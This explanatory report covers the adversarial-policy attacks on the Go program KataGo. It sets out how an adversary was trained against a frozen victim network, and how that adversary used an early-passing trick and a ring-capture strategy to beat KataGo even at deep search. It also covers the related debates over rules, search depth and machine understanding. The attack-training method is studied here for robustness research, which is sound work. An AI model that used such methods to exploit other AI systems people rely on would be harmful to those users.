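# Adversarial exploits of superhuman Go programs as evidence against machine understanding

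## Go, self-play programs and what it means to understand a game

Go is a two-player board game that began in China more than 2,500 years ago. One player has black stones and the other has white, and they take turns placing them on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computers played Go poorly for decades but now play it far better than any person. One of the strongest programs, KataGo, is free to download, so it is easy to study. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) showed that KataGo can lose to strategies that human amateurs beat easily. One strategy gets KataGo to pass too early, and another gets it to lose a large ring of its own stones. These adversarial exploits bear on an older dispute about whether a machine that does a task well also understands it.

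### Capture, life and territory

A stone never moves once it is on the board, but it can be captured, and most of the game follows from how capture works. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in a corner. Stones of one colour on neighbouring points form a group and share their liberties. When the opponent occupies the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board, whether it has one stone or fifty. A group with one liberty left is in atari, a concept beginners learn in their first lesson. The opponent can capture it on the next move, so its owner must extend it to gain liberties, capture some of the surrounding stones, or give the group up.

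A group with two eyes cannot be captured. An eye is an empty point that a group completely encloses. Suppose a black group has one eye and White has filled every liberty outside it. White can then play into the eye. The white stone has no liberty there, but it takes Black's last one, and because the capturing player removes enemy stones first, the black group is captured. If the group has two eyes, a white stone in either one leaves Black the other as a liberty, so it captures nothing and has no liberty itself. Most rules forbid such a suicide, and under the rest the stone is removed immediately. To capture the group, White would have to fill both eyes in one move, which is impossible. The group is therefore alive, and Black does not need another move to defend it. A group that cannot make two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

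A group without two eyes may still save itself by capturing first. When two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes and neither can escape, the players race to fill each other's liberties. In the simplest case, the number of liberties and who moves first decide the race. If each group has four liberties, whoever moves first wins, but a group with five liberties beats a group with four even if the other side starts. In some races, neither player can fill the last shared liberties without putting their own stones in atari, so both leave them empty and both groups live, which Go players call seki.

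Another rule prevents endless repetition. In the shape called ko, White captures a single black stone with a stone that Black could immediately capture in return, which would restore the earlier position and let the cycle repeat. The ko rule forbids this immediate recapture. Black must first play elsewhere, ideally making a threat that White has to answer, and may recapture after White answers. A threat in one corner can therefore decide a ko fight in another. Many rule sets also ban any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

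Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that most programs use, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives komi, typically 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second; the half point rules out a draw. Before scoring, human players agree which remaining stones are dead and remove them. Programs usually skip this step. Wang and colleagues explain that under KataGo's rules, the final board is scored automatically, so an uncaptured dead stone can still deprive the opponent of territory.

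To even out a game between unequal players, the weaker one takes Black and starts with handicap stones already on the board, commonly two to nine. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan, and a difference of one rank corresponds to roughly one handicap stone. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan, with much smaller steps. Wang and colleagues judge that a professional given nine stones would win practically every game against any opponent, human or machine.

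### From AlphaGo to KataGo

As Plaat (2020) recounts in *Learning to Play*, most game programs since the early 1950s have had two parts: a search function that looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function that scores each position. The classic search method, minimax, tries every move down to some depth, because a move that looks harmless may hide an attack that appears only several turns later. Deep Blue, a chess program of this design, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Go was harder because it offers far more moves at each turn and nobody managed to write a good evaluation function. Monte Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, made programs much stronger by sampling promising lines of play and deliberately leaving others out. Programs then began to evaluate positions with neural networks, which are formulas with millions of numbers set by training.

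DeepMind's AlphaGo combined the two techniques. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Specialists had thought such a result was at least ten years away. Commentators called some of its moves beautiful and creative, and move 37 of the second game is still the usual example of machine originality.

The first AlphaGo learned partly from human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and learned only from games against itself, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, estimates that DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero used as much computation as a single specialised chip would perform in about 41 years. David Wu based KataGo on AlphaZero's design but made it learn with far less computation. After 19 days on fewer than 30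 graphics processors, and 4.2 million games, KataGo had overtaken ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, using about a fiftieth of the computation. Volunteers later continued the training on their own machines. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had been trained on about 57 million games.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces two main outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a first guess at what is worth playing. The second is an estimate of who will win. The parts that produce these outputs are usually called the policy network and the value network, although in KataGo they are two branches of a single network.

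The network receives the position as a stack of yes-or-no maps of the board, with a short list of numbers for the rules and the komi. Some maps show where the stones are and where the last five moves were played. Others carry hand-coded knowledge of Go, which AlphaZero did not receive. They mark stones with exactly one, two or three liberties, points where ko forbids a move, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder, a running sequence of ataris. They also mark pass-alive areas, where a player's stones would be safe even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. A network with these inputs does not have to learn what atari is, because every position comes with that information, but it may not use the information well on an unusual board.

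Most layers of the network combine each point only with its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone must pass through many layers before it can affect the evaluation of a local fight. Wu added a few layers that take averages and maxima over the whole board, which lets some kinds of information reach distant points in fewer layers.

The network's first guesses then steer a Monte Carlo tree search. The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. On each pass it starts from the current board and walks down the tree, and at every position it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

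$$V(c) + 1.1 \cdot P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1 + N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy network gave it, $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $N_{\text{total}}$ is the total number of tries for all the alternatives. When the search reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the averages for the moves that led there. Each pass counts as one visit, and more visits mean deeper reading. At the end KataGo generally plays the move that the search has tried most.

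In an invented example, a favourite move has a value of 0.60, a policy probability of 50 per cent and 80 visits after 100 passes, so its total under the formula is about 0.67. A rival move has a value of 0.55 and one visit. If the policy network gave the rival 10 per cent, its total is 1.10 and the search tries it next. If the network gave it 1 per cent, its total is about 0.61 and the search does not try it yet. Search can correct the network's initial estimates, but those estimates also determine which moves it examines first. KataGo also uses its own policy network to predict the opponent's replies, so a plan that the network rates as poor gets few visits, whichever player would carry it out.

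### How KataGo learned

In self-play, the program plays both sides of a game, using search to choose moves, and then trains its network on the record. The policy network learns to reproduce the search's distribution of visits across moves, and the value network learns to predict the winner. Since a network plays better with search than without it, learning to copy the search improves the network. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Each new version had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one to replace it.

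Each game gives the value network only one result to learn from, so it benefits from many quick games, while the policy network learns better from thorough searches. Wu compromised by searching fully on a quarter of the turns, with 600 and later 1,000 positions in the tree, searching the others quickly, and training only on the fully searched turns.

Self-play also needs a way to find moves that the program does not already favour. Like AlphaZero, KataGo mixes random noise into the policy at the start of each search. Wu noticed in informal tests that noise alone was not always enough, because a good move could look bad on first evaluation and the search would then abandon it. He therefore made the search revisit every move it had tried a minimum number of times, and removed the wasted visits from the record before training.

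KataGo learns to predict the winner, the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board. If it loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership map shows where the mistake was, which the result alone does not. In short comparison runs, training took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength without the score and ownership targets, and about 1.55 times as long without the hand-coded Go features.

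### Why an easy weakness looked unlikely

Go is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In such games, a strategy's exploitability is how much better an ideal opponent does against it than against perfect play. A strategy has zero exploitability if it is part of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by switching alone. It may not take full advantage of a weak opponent's mistakes, but no opponent can exploit it.

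Some idealised forms of self-play provably converge on an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. In one of these, fictitious play, which George Brown described in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the other's past play, and these averages converge. The same intuition applies in practice. If a program has a weakness that is easy to exploit, one copy of it should stumble on the exploit during training and start winning with it, and the other should learn the defence.

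KataGo departs from the ideal in three ways. It trains against recent versions of itself, never against a perfect opponent. Its network can only approximate the right judgement. And its 57 million training games cover a tiny fraction of Go's roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions. Wang and colleagues took it as certain that the program had weaknesses. The open question was whether anyone could find one without building a stronger player.

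Researchers also knew that self-play can cycle through strategies without getting stronger overall when strength is not transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every choice beats one rival and loses to another. But Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that real games such as Go become more transitive as skill rises. On that view, the stronger player wins among experts, and such cycles disappear. Their argument gave reason to expect that anything able to beat KataGo would also be very good at Go.

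To test the expectation, the attackers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. Researchers call KataGo, whose network stays fixed, the victim, and the program that trains against it the adversary. The adversaries beat KataGo but lost to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. The wins formed a cycle, although the spinning top theory, as Czarnecki's group called it, predicted hardly any cycles at this level of play.

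### How far above people KataGo plays

Players' strength is usually measured in Elo points, a scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. When Wang and colleagues wrote, the best human player was rated 3,845. They estimated that KataGo played at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, when it used the policy network's choice directly, without search. With 8 search steps per move, its rating rose to about 3,063, high enough for the world's top 500. Above 128 steps it was superhuman, and at 512 it reached about 4,500, which means it should beat the best human in roughly 98 games out of 100.

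These figures are estimates rather than tournament results. They start from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Wang and colleagues assumed that this program, with a very large search, would beat the best living player at least nine times in ten, then used matches between programs to estimate KataGo's strength. Twenty straight wins strictly support a winning rate of only about 83 per cent. Using that rate instead would lower every estimate by a little over 100 Elo points, but KataGo at 512 visits would still be far stronger than any human. The assumption that Elo strength is transitive is more of a problem, because the exploits are a case where it isn't. The estimate still looks sound for opponents who play ordinary Go.

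A match in Seoul in July 2026 offers a more direct comparison. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo and received two handicap stones in each. He lost the first badly and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that his win in the second game made him the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. The terms favoured him heavily. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his lead before the first move of the deciding game at 18.5 points and his initial chance of winning at 99 per cent. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. KataGo also had to stop calculating while he thought, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin planned to avoid fights and hold on to his lead, which is sound handicap play and does not depend on a flaw in the program.

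### From a lost game to a judgement about understanding

So a program can be far stronger than every human player and still lose to a plan that a novice would see through. This raises two separate questions. The first is whether such a loss shows that the program lacks a concept. The second is whether lacking that concept would count against crediting the program with original insight.

A program lacks a concept if it fails to apply a distinction across the cases where that distinction matters in the game. One blunder is poor evidence of this, because strong players sometimes overlook an atari when they are tired or short of time, and nobody concludes that they don't know what atari is. The evidence would be much better if the program failed whenever a certain feature was on the board, stopped failing when the feature was removed, and still failed with ample time to search when the feature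 was present. Even then, the gap might be confined to positions so rare that training hardly covered them, and one would still have to decide how narrow a gap can be before "lacks the concept" is the wrong description.

Professionals study the games of AlphaGo and its successors for ideas that had not occurred to them. If a program that supplies such original ideas also misses something elementary, one might conclude that it found the ideas through an enormous amount of trial, without understanding them. Alternatively, the program may have insight into one part of the game while being ignorant of another, as people can be.

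This report uses "understanding a game" to mean grasping why positions are good or bad in a way that carries over to unfamiliar cases. A player may show this grasp through play alone, without being able to explain it, though philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for understanding.

An original insight is a new and valuable idea reached by grasping something about the problem, not by luck or blind trial. A program's move can be new to every expert and win the game without showing how the program found it.

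## The first exploit: KataGo is led to pass too early

Like any player, the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo could only place a stone or pass on its turn. While choosing a move, it could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the millions of numbers inside the network. The first weakness discovered concerned how a game of Go ends.

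### Training a program to beat one opponent

A program in self-play learns from the moves of both sides, but the adversary learned only from its own, because KataGo's moves would have taught it to play like KataGo. KataGo also stayed fixed while the adversary trained. Unlike an opponent in self-play, it never learned a defence, so the same trick kept working over thousands of games.

The adversary also has to predict KataGo's replies, and its own policy network would predict them poorly. Wang and colleagues therefore changed one step of the tree search. The search picks which of the adversary's moves to examine with much the same formula as KataGo's, but it draws KataGo's moves at random from the probabilities that KataGo's policy network gives. If that network gives passing a 90% probability in a certain position, about 90% of the simulated games that reach the position continue with a pass,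 and the search soon shows whether that pass loses.

This sampling search models KataGo well when KataGo plays without searching, but underestimates its strength when it does search. A slightly more exact variant averages the network's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board, as KataGo does. A recursive variant predicts KataGo's moves far better by running KataGo's full search at each simulated KataGo turn, but this multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses, so it is practical only against a shallow search.

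Wang and colleagues started the adversary's network from random weights. They assumed an attacker could not copy KataGo's weights, and they thought a random start would encourage exploration, whereas a copy of KataGo might just have become a stronger Go player. But a random player loses nearly every game against KataGo, so it has almost no wins to learn from. They eased this problem by keeping KataGo's score and ownership targets, which let the network learn something even from a lost game. They also trained the adversary against six KataGo networks in order of increasing strength, all playing without search. The first came from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to the next whenever it was winning more than half its games.

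The whole run took about 92,000 games and the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train the strongest victim. The adversary's network was also small and needed about a forty-eighth as much arithmetic per position as the victim's. The small amount of computation matters because a program could also beat KataGo by being better at Go, which would reveal no special weakness. The adversary was not better at Go, since one of the researchers, a novice, beat it overwhelmingly.

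Wang and colleagues note that Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile built a similar attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. The attack won 90 per cent of games when the replica did not search and 65 per cent when it used 800 visits.

### A corner and some dead stones

*Adversarial policies in Go*, a website by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, describes the adversary's strategy, which looks hopeless. The adversary builds a small territory in one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo and places weak stones in KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the weak stones still on the board.

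The matches used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a compact rule set for automatic scoring. Under these rules, neither player scores an empty area that touches stones of both colours. If White has walled off an area of 100 points with three hopeless black stones inside it, human players would remove the stones and give White all 100 points. Tromp-Taylor scoring gives Black three points for the stones, and if the other 97 points form one connected area, nobody gets them. The adversary's corner has no KataGo stones in it, so it counts in full.

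Against the strongest KataGo network without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Wang and colleagues examined a sample of 250 games. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent in every game and predicted an average lead of 134.5 points, although KataGo was one move from losing by an average of 86 points.

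On the adversary's second-to-last move, its network's estimate of the final score was typically off by about two points, while KataGo's was off by more than 200. So even a small neural network can judge these positions correctly after training on them. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo went wrong because the games were so unlike its self-play games.

The researchers also tested whether any nonsensical play would beat KataGo. A program that played random legal moves as near the edge of the board as possible won 45 per cent of its games as White against the same victim. But its wins usually came from the komi, and it almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that chose its moves entirely at random. The adversary had beaten that older network early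 in its training, but by the end, when it had specialised in the newest network's mistakes, its win rate against the older one had fallen to around 22 per cent.

### The dispute over the scoring rules

Many Go players thought the result was worthless. Within days of the paper's release, Hecate He (2022) reported on the AI news site Synced that Go players and machine-learning researchers were questioning it because the tactic would lose badly under more common rules. One player wrote in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset". Every rule set on that server lets players remove dead stones before scoring, so KataGo would have won there. A former moderator remembered a cheater who had used several accounts to trick a bot into passing early. The bot's owner had a fairly easy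 fix.

Other critics thought that KataGo had trained under different rules from those used in the matches. Its self-play games used Tromp-Taylor rules with one change: before scoring, the computer removes enemy stones inside a player's pass-alive territory, meaning territory that would stay safe even if the player passed every turn. In a Reddit discussion in November 2022, Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who later co-wrote the paper, argued that this change accounted for the whole exploit. Adam Gleave, who managed the project, answered that the matches had kept the change, but KataGo's territory was not pass-alive because the adversary could surround and capture its walls if KataGo only passed. The adversary's stones would therefore have stayed on the board, and KataGo would have lost under its training rules as well. Pelrine accepted that more than a scoring trick was involved. A critic in the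 LessWrong thread *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* withdrew the same objection after looking up the definition of pass-alive.

Some people on LessWrong defended the early pass as good design, since people who play against KataGo do not want to wait while it captures every dead stone. KataGo has optional settings for this purpose, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off. The network also receives the rules as input. Wu estimated that games under the exact rules of the matches made up a few per cent of its training data, or as much as 20 per cent if games with different ko and suicide rules are included, since those differences do not matter here. Tony Wang argued on LessWrong that the attack was a genuine exploit of the policy network, because it triggered a failure that KataGo's training should have taught it to avoid.

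The researchers have the stronger argument about the rules, because KataGo had trained on the rules under which it lost. But the Go players were right that the adversary's stones were dead, and KataGo would have had a large lead if they had been removed. Its network's only mistake was failing to account for the need, under these rules, to capture those stones before it could safely pass.

### What a little search changes

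A small amount of search nearly removes the error. If the search tries a pass by KataGo and then a pass by the adversary, the simulated game ends, and the program can count the result exactly instead of relying on its value network. When the adversary used sampling search, its win rate fell from 100 per cent to about 15 per cent once KataGo used 8 visits per move. Recursive search raised the rate to 88 per cent, but it fell to 8 per cent at 16 visits, and the trick no longer worked at 32. Letting the adversary search more deeply did not help. One Reddit user's graphics card ran 200 visits a second, so 32 visits would take it about a sixth of a second. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman only above 128 visits, so the passing trick does not beat a superhuman opponent.

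The first version of the paper described a stronger attack, which won more than half its games against KataGo at 64 visits. According to a commenter in the LessWrong thread, Wu tried the published positions. He found that the network tended to pass when it played without search, but he could not get KataGo to pass with even a tiny amount of search. The figures in the 2023 version are much closer to his results.

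Wu also replied in xutw21's Reddit thread, where he called the research good and interesting but objected to calling KataGo "near-superhuman" at 64 visits. That may be true of ordinary positions, he argued, but a program needs more search when a position is unlike any in its training. In his view, AlphaZero's method produces superhuman play only in positions that resemble those from self-play. He doubted that any general remedy could work without something like search, and compared the network's first guess to an optical illusion that a person sees through after a second or two of thought. In serious matches, he said, programs use millions of visits per move. When he later added ring positions to KataGo's training, he did not add the passing ones, according to a post in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*.

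Gleave agreed that search looked promising as a defence. But he pointed out that some bots on public Go servers beat strong players without it, and that well-known programs for the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 did not use search. He conceded that the attack might look contrived, but he was interested in why self-play had not found and removed the weakness.

Another Reddit commenter suggested a reason. KataGo searches while it trains. If the search explores scattering dead stones in enemy territory, it finds the refutation and KataGo plays something else. The network trains on the resulting games, which rarely contain boards full of scattered stones, so it never has to learn the danger without relying on search. The commenter offered no test, but the idea fits how KataGo learns.

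Without search, KataGo failed to distinguish dead stones that it could leave alone from dead stones that it had to capture under these rules, and it did so with near-total confidence. But the distinction comes from a scoring convention that many Go players have never used, and KataGo can apply it with a fraction of a second of search. The passing exploit is therefore good evidence that the value network's confidence is unreliable on unfamiliar positions, but weak evidence that KataGo is missing a concept of Go.

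### A rule against early passing

To test whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added a rule to KataGo that removes passing from its options after each search unless its only remaining legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. The rule also stops it from playing inside that territory, where it might otherwise fill its own liberties until it lost the stones. The adversary lost every game against the altered program, 1,000 in one test and 1,600 in another. The rule weakened KataGo's ordinary play only slightly. The altered version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither searched, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

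The rule makes KataGo keep playing long after the result is clear, which people find frustrating, and it makes the program rely on its programmers' knowledge of which territory is safe. It also creates a new weakness in seki, where the player who moves first loses stones and passing is often correct. In one position KataGo, playing Black, was ahead by 8.5 points. Without the rule it passed and went on to win, but the rule forced it to play into the seki, where White could capture its stones and win by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues discovered this weakness when they trained another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random numbers. It repeatedly set up similar positions to beat the altered program, but lost to the original.

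The researchers also trained a new adversary against the altered program, again from a random start. With the passing trick blocked, this adversary learned to capture a large ring of KataGo's stones.

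## The second exploit: KataGo loses a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues named the new program the cyclic adversary, after the shape of the groups it captures. A cyclic group connects to itself to form a ring. Small rings are common in Go, since the stones around a one-point eye form one. Large rings that could still die are very rare in normal games, but the cyclic adversary sets one up in game after game. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer from February 2023, David Wu estimated that such rings occur in fewer than one in a thousand normal games, and wrote that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years.

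### One game, move by move

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, analysed a typical win by the adversary. The full record is on the *Game analysis* page of the project's website. KataGo played Black and used 1,600 visits per move, far more than it needs to be superhuman. The adversary, a version from late in its training, played White and used 600 visits per move. KataGo followed the rule against early passing.

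White's opening moves were odd and weak. By move 9 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 per cent, and Pelrine judged that a human in a high-level match would also have a large advantage from that position. At move 20 White began to build a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape that players would normally write off as dead. The adversary does this consistently. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo often does not answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

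At move 74 White started to use the stones that looked dead. Over the next hundred-odd moves it led Black into building a ring of stones in the top left, with White stones inside it, while White closed in from outside. A player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* looked at several of the games and said that KataGo seems to treat the stones inside the ring as dead, but cannot capture them immediately. Until it does, they take up liberties on the inside while the adversary fills the liberties on the outside.

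KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the ring at move 189. Up to that point, straightforward moves would have saved it and won the game by a huge margin. Pelrine thought that any human of KataGo's usual strength would have considered these moves trivial, and that someone who had played for only a few months might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that nothing could save the ring. The game continued for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

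In such games KataGo typically gives itself a better than 99 per cent chance of winning for most of the game. For much of that time the estimate is reasonable, because KataGo is far ahead and could stay there with a few ordinary moves. But the estimate stays high after the ring can no longer escape. Wang and colleagues found that it often collapses only one move before the capture. In 25 of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the last chance to save the game came, on average, about six moves before the capture.

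In another game, which KataGo played with 4,096 visits, its estimate swung back and forth during a ko fight. It fell from 91 per cent at move 248 to below 1 per cent at move 250, then rose above 99 per cent by move 254. It fell below 1 per cent at move 266, returned to 99 per cent at move 268 and fell again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. A ko fight can be hard to predict, which is a reason for a middling estimate rather than near-certainty. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

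### How often the adversary wins

The finished adversary, still using 600 visits per move, played KataGo at four depths of search, with passing allowed:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The rule against early passing made little difference. With it, KataGo lost all 1,048 games without search and 1,007 of 1,052 at 4,096 visits.

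Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. ELF OpenGo searched about a hundredth as much when it beat professionals. The last two win rates come from only 50 games each, with 95 per cent intervals of about 69 to 91 per cent and about 58 to 84 per cent, so the difference between them could be due to chance. KataGo also ran many more search threads in parallel at ten million visits, which tends to make each visit less useful. But the drop from 97.3 per cent is too large to be due to chance, so deeper search does help KataGo.

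The games are rarely close. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on the same website, lists six wins against KataGo at ten million visits, by 89.5 to 167.5 points. It also lists two losses, by 127.5 and 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set up one large capture, and if the capture fails, it has almost nothing left.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all of them it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it did not, and KataGo rescued the stones. One cause was the sampling search, which assumes that KataGo does not search. The adversary predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so it delayed the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the ring to another of its groups. KataGo may have detected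 the danger, but these moves are also a normal way to finish a game with a large lead.

The win rates understate how often KataGo gets into a losing position. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at one million visits, but Pelrine found that in five of those nine it had reached a winning position and then blundered. KataGo was therefore losing at some point in 46 of the 50 games. When the researchers let the adversary simulate KataGo's search as well as its network, it found the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of them, while the hardest needed 100,000.

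The adversary trained on about a million games, under 2 per cent of the number used to train KataGo, but this took about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The share of computation was higher because the adversary played 28 versions of KataGo in turn, from a small early network without search to the strongest one with 131,072 visits per move, and each doubling of KataGo's search roughly doubled the computation per game. Much less training would have been enough to show the weakness, since an earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6 per cent of KataGo's computation, already won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

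Among the cruder programs, the random and edge-playing ones no longer won any games once KataGo had the passing rule, and one that mirrored KataGo's moves won very few. When the adversary played on smaller boards, it won only on those of at least 12 lines by 12, and it built rings only on boards of that size or larger.

The strategy occasionally worked against programs that the adversary had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero, another free program modelled on DeepMind's, and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched deeply enough to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits. These rates are low, but the adversary chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

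### What deeper search repairs

KataGo wins more often when it searches more, but this may not be because it judges rings better. The adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searches more, and KataGo might also build fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare the second possibility to a person who hates mushrooms and so is unlikely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

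To test KataGo's judgement more directly, Pelrine took ten games that it had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. He chose positions where good and bad moves were easy to tell apart. The team then gave KataGo the same positions with more visits and noted which move it ranked first:

| Visits | Winning move | Inconclusive move | Losing move |
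|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

An inconclusive move only postpones the decision, usually by making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

Most of these mistakes disappear at a depth that KataGo can reach in a serious match, which fits Wu's argument that unfamiliar positions need more search. But the ten positions came from games against an earlier adversary, which had trained against KataGo with at most 256 visits. The finished adversary had trained against much deeper search and learned to set longer traps. Pelrine compared 25 of the earlier adversary's wins with 25 of the finished adversary's wins against KataGo at ten million visits. The average distance from KataGo's last chance to the capture grew from 6.4 moves to 8.4, which would be unlikely by chance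 (p = 0.014). The distance was only three moves in six of the earlier games and at least five in all of the later ones.

KataGo can solve the short traps if it searches deeply enough. When the team retested the six three-move positions, KataGo found a winning move in five of them with 500,000 visits. It missed the sixth at one million visits but solved it at 2.5 million.

Some of the longer traps are far harder. The team gave KataGo a billion visits for each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, and it chose a losing move in all five. On the home computer mentioned above, a billion visits would take more than four days per move. These positions are probably harder than the average ring because they all came from lost games, but the results still rule out search as a practical defense against the finished adversary.

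KataGo's search method suggests why it needs so many visits. If the search follows a line all the way to the capture, the stones disappear from the simulated board and the network no longer has to evaluate whether the ring is safe. But to get that far, the search has to use its visits on a long sequence that the network rates as harmless, and it spreads them thinly when every move seems to win. A player in the forum thread tried a position from one of the games and found that, after 10,000 visits, KataGo had given every legal move at least 50.

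More search thus makes up for the network's misjudgement without correcting it. A person who sees that the ring is short of liberties can tell that it needs help without reading the whole sequence. KataGo often finds the rescue only if it has time to work through the capture. This makes the ring exploit much better evidence of a missing concept than the passing exploit.

The depth KataGo needs also depends on its network and on the attacker. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a different ring attack that won 91.5 per cent of games against a later, retrained network at 512 visits but only 5 per cent at 4,096. In August 2026 KataGo's public training run began switching to transformers, a different type of network, so the 2023 win rates do not measure the current program.

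### From groups short of liberties to rings

The adversary did not build rings at first. Pelrine traced its development by sampling games from about ten stages of its training, with five games at each stage against each of four versions of KataGo. In every game he examined, the adversary won through a large capture that KataGo had misjudged, never just because KataGo played too cautiously.

At first, the adversary regularly beat only a small, early KataGo network playing without search. Pelrine could not find a consistent plan in these games. The network seemed to have trouble counting liberties in many kinds of position, and the adversary won by making whatever capture was available.

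About two-fifths of the way through training, the adversary developed a clear strategy. It let KataGo build a very large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. KataGo played as if the group were safe, even when it was about to run out of liberties. Often KataGo itself filled one of the last two liberties to connect two parts of the group, which let the adversary capture everything on the next move. Some of these groups were rings, but most were not.

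This attack beat the strongest KataGo network when the network played without search, but almost never won when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. KataGo could usually save the group, or the important part of it, until just before the capture, so a short search could reveal the danger.

Oddly, the small early network became harder to beat at this stage. Pelrine does not think it understood the threat any better. When it was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, including captures of the stones in atari, and some of these happened to save the large group. He compares it to a human beginner who defends at random because they cannot tell when a defence is needed. The stronger network took more points instead of making those defensive moves, and lost.

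About halfway through training, rings became the adversary's main target. For a long time these attacks worked well only against KataGo without search, probably because too few moves separated KataGo's last chance to save the ring from the capture. The attacks that succeeded at 4,096 visits seemed to need a gap of at least three moves. Towards the end of training, the adversary began to leave longer gaps, and it then started to win consistently against deeper search.

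This history supports the idea that the ring is a special problem for KataGo. Large groups short of liberties also fooled its network, but search easily corrected those mistakes. A contributor to the forum thread pointed out that the attacks found so far fell into clear categories: passing, groups with few liberties, and rings. The noise patterns that fool image-recognition programs do not fall into such clear categories, and the contributor hoped that KataGo could learn the Go categories one by one.

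### A novice beats the adversary

The results look strange when converted to Elo ratings. The adversary's win rate of 97.3 per cent against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. If Elo ratings applied here in the usual way, adding KataGo's own lead over people would put the adversary more than 1,200 points above the best human player.

The adversary plays like a beginner. Tony Wang, a Go novice and one of the paper's lead authors, beat the finished version twice, by 65.5 points as White and by 36.5 as Black, according to *Human games*, another page on the project's website. The team also let the public play against the adversary for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu. GNU Go, an older free program, ranks higher on the same server, between 10 and 11 kyu.

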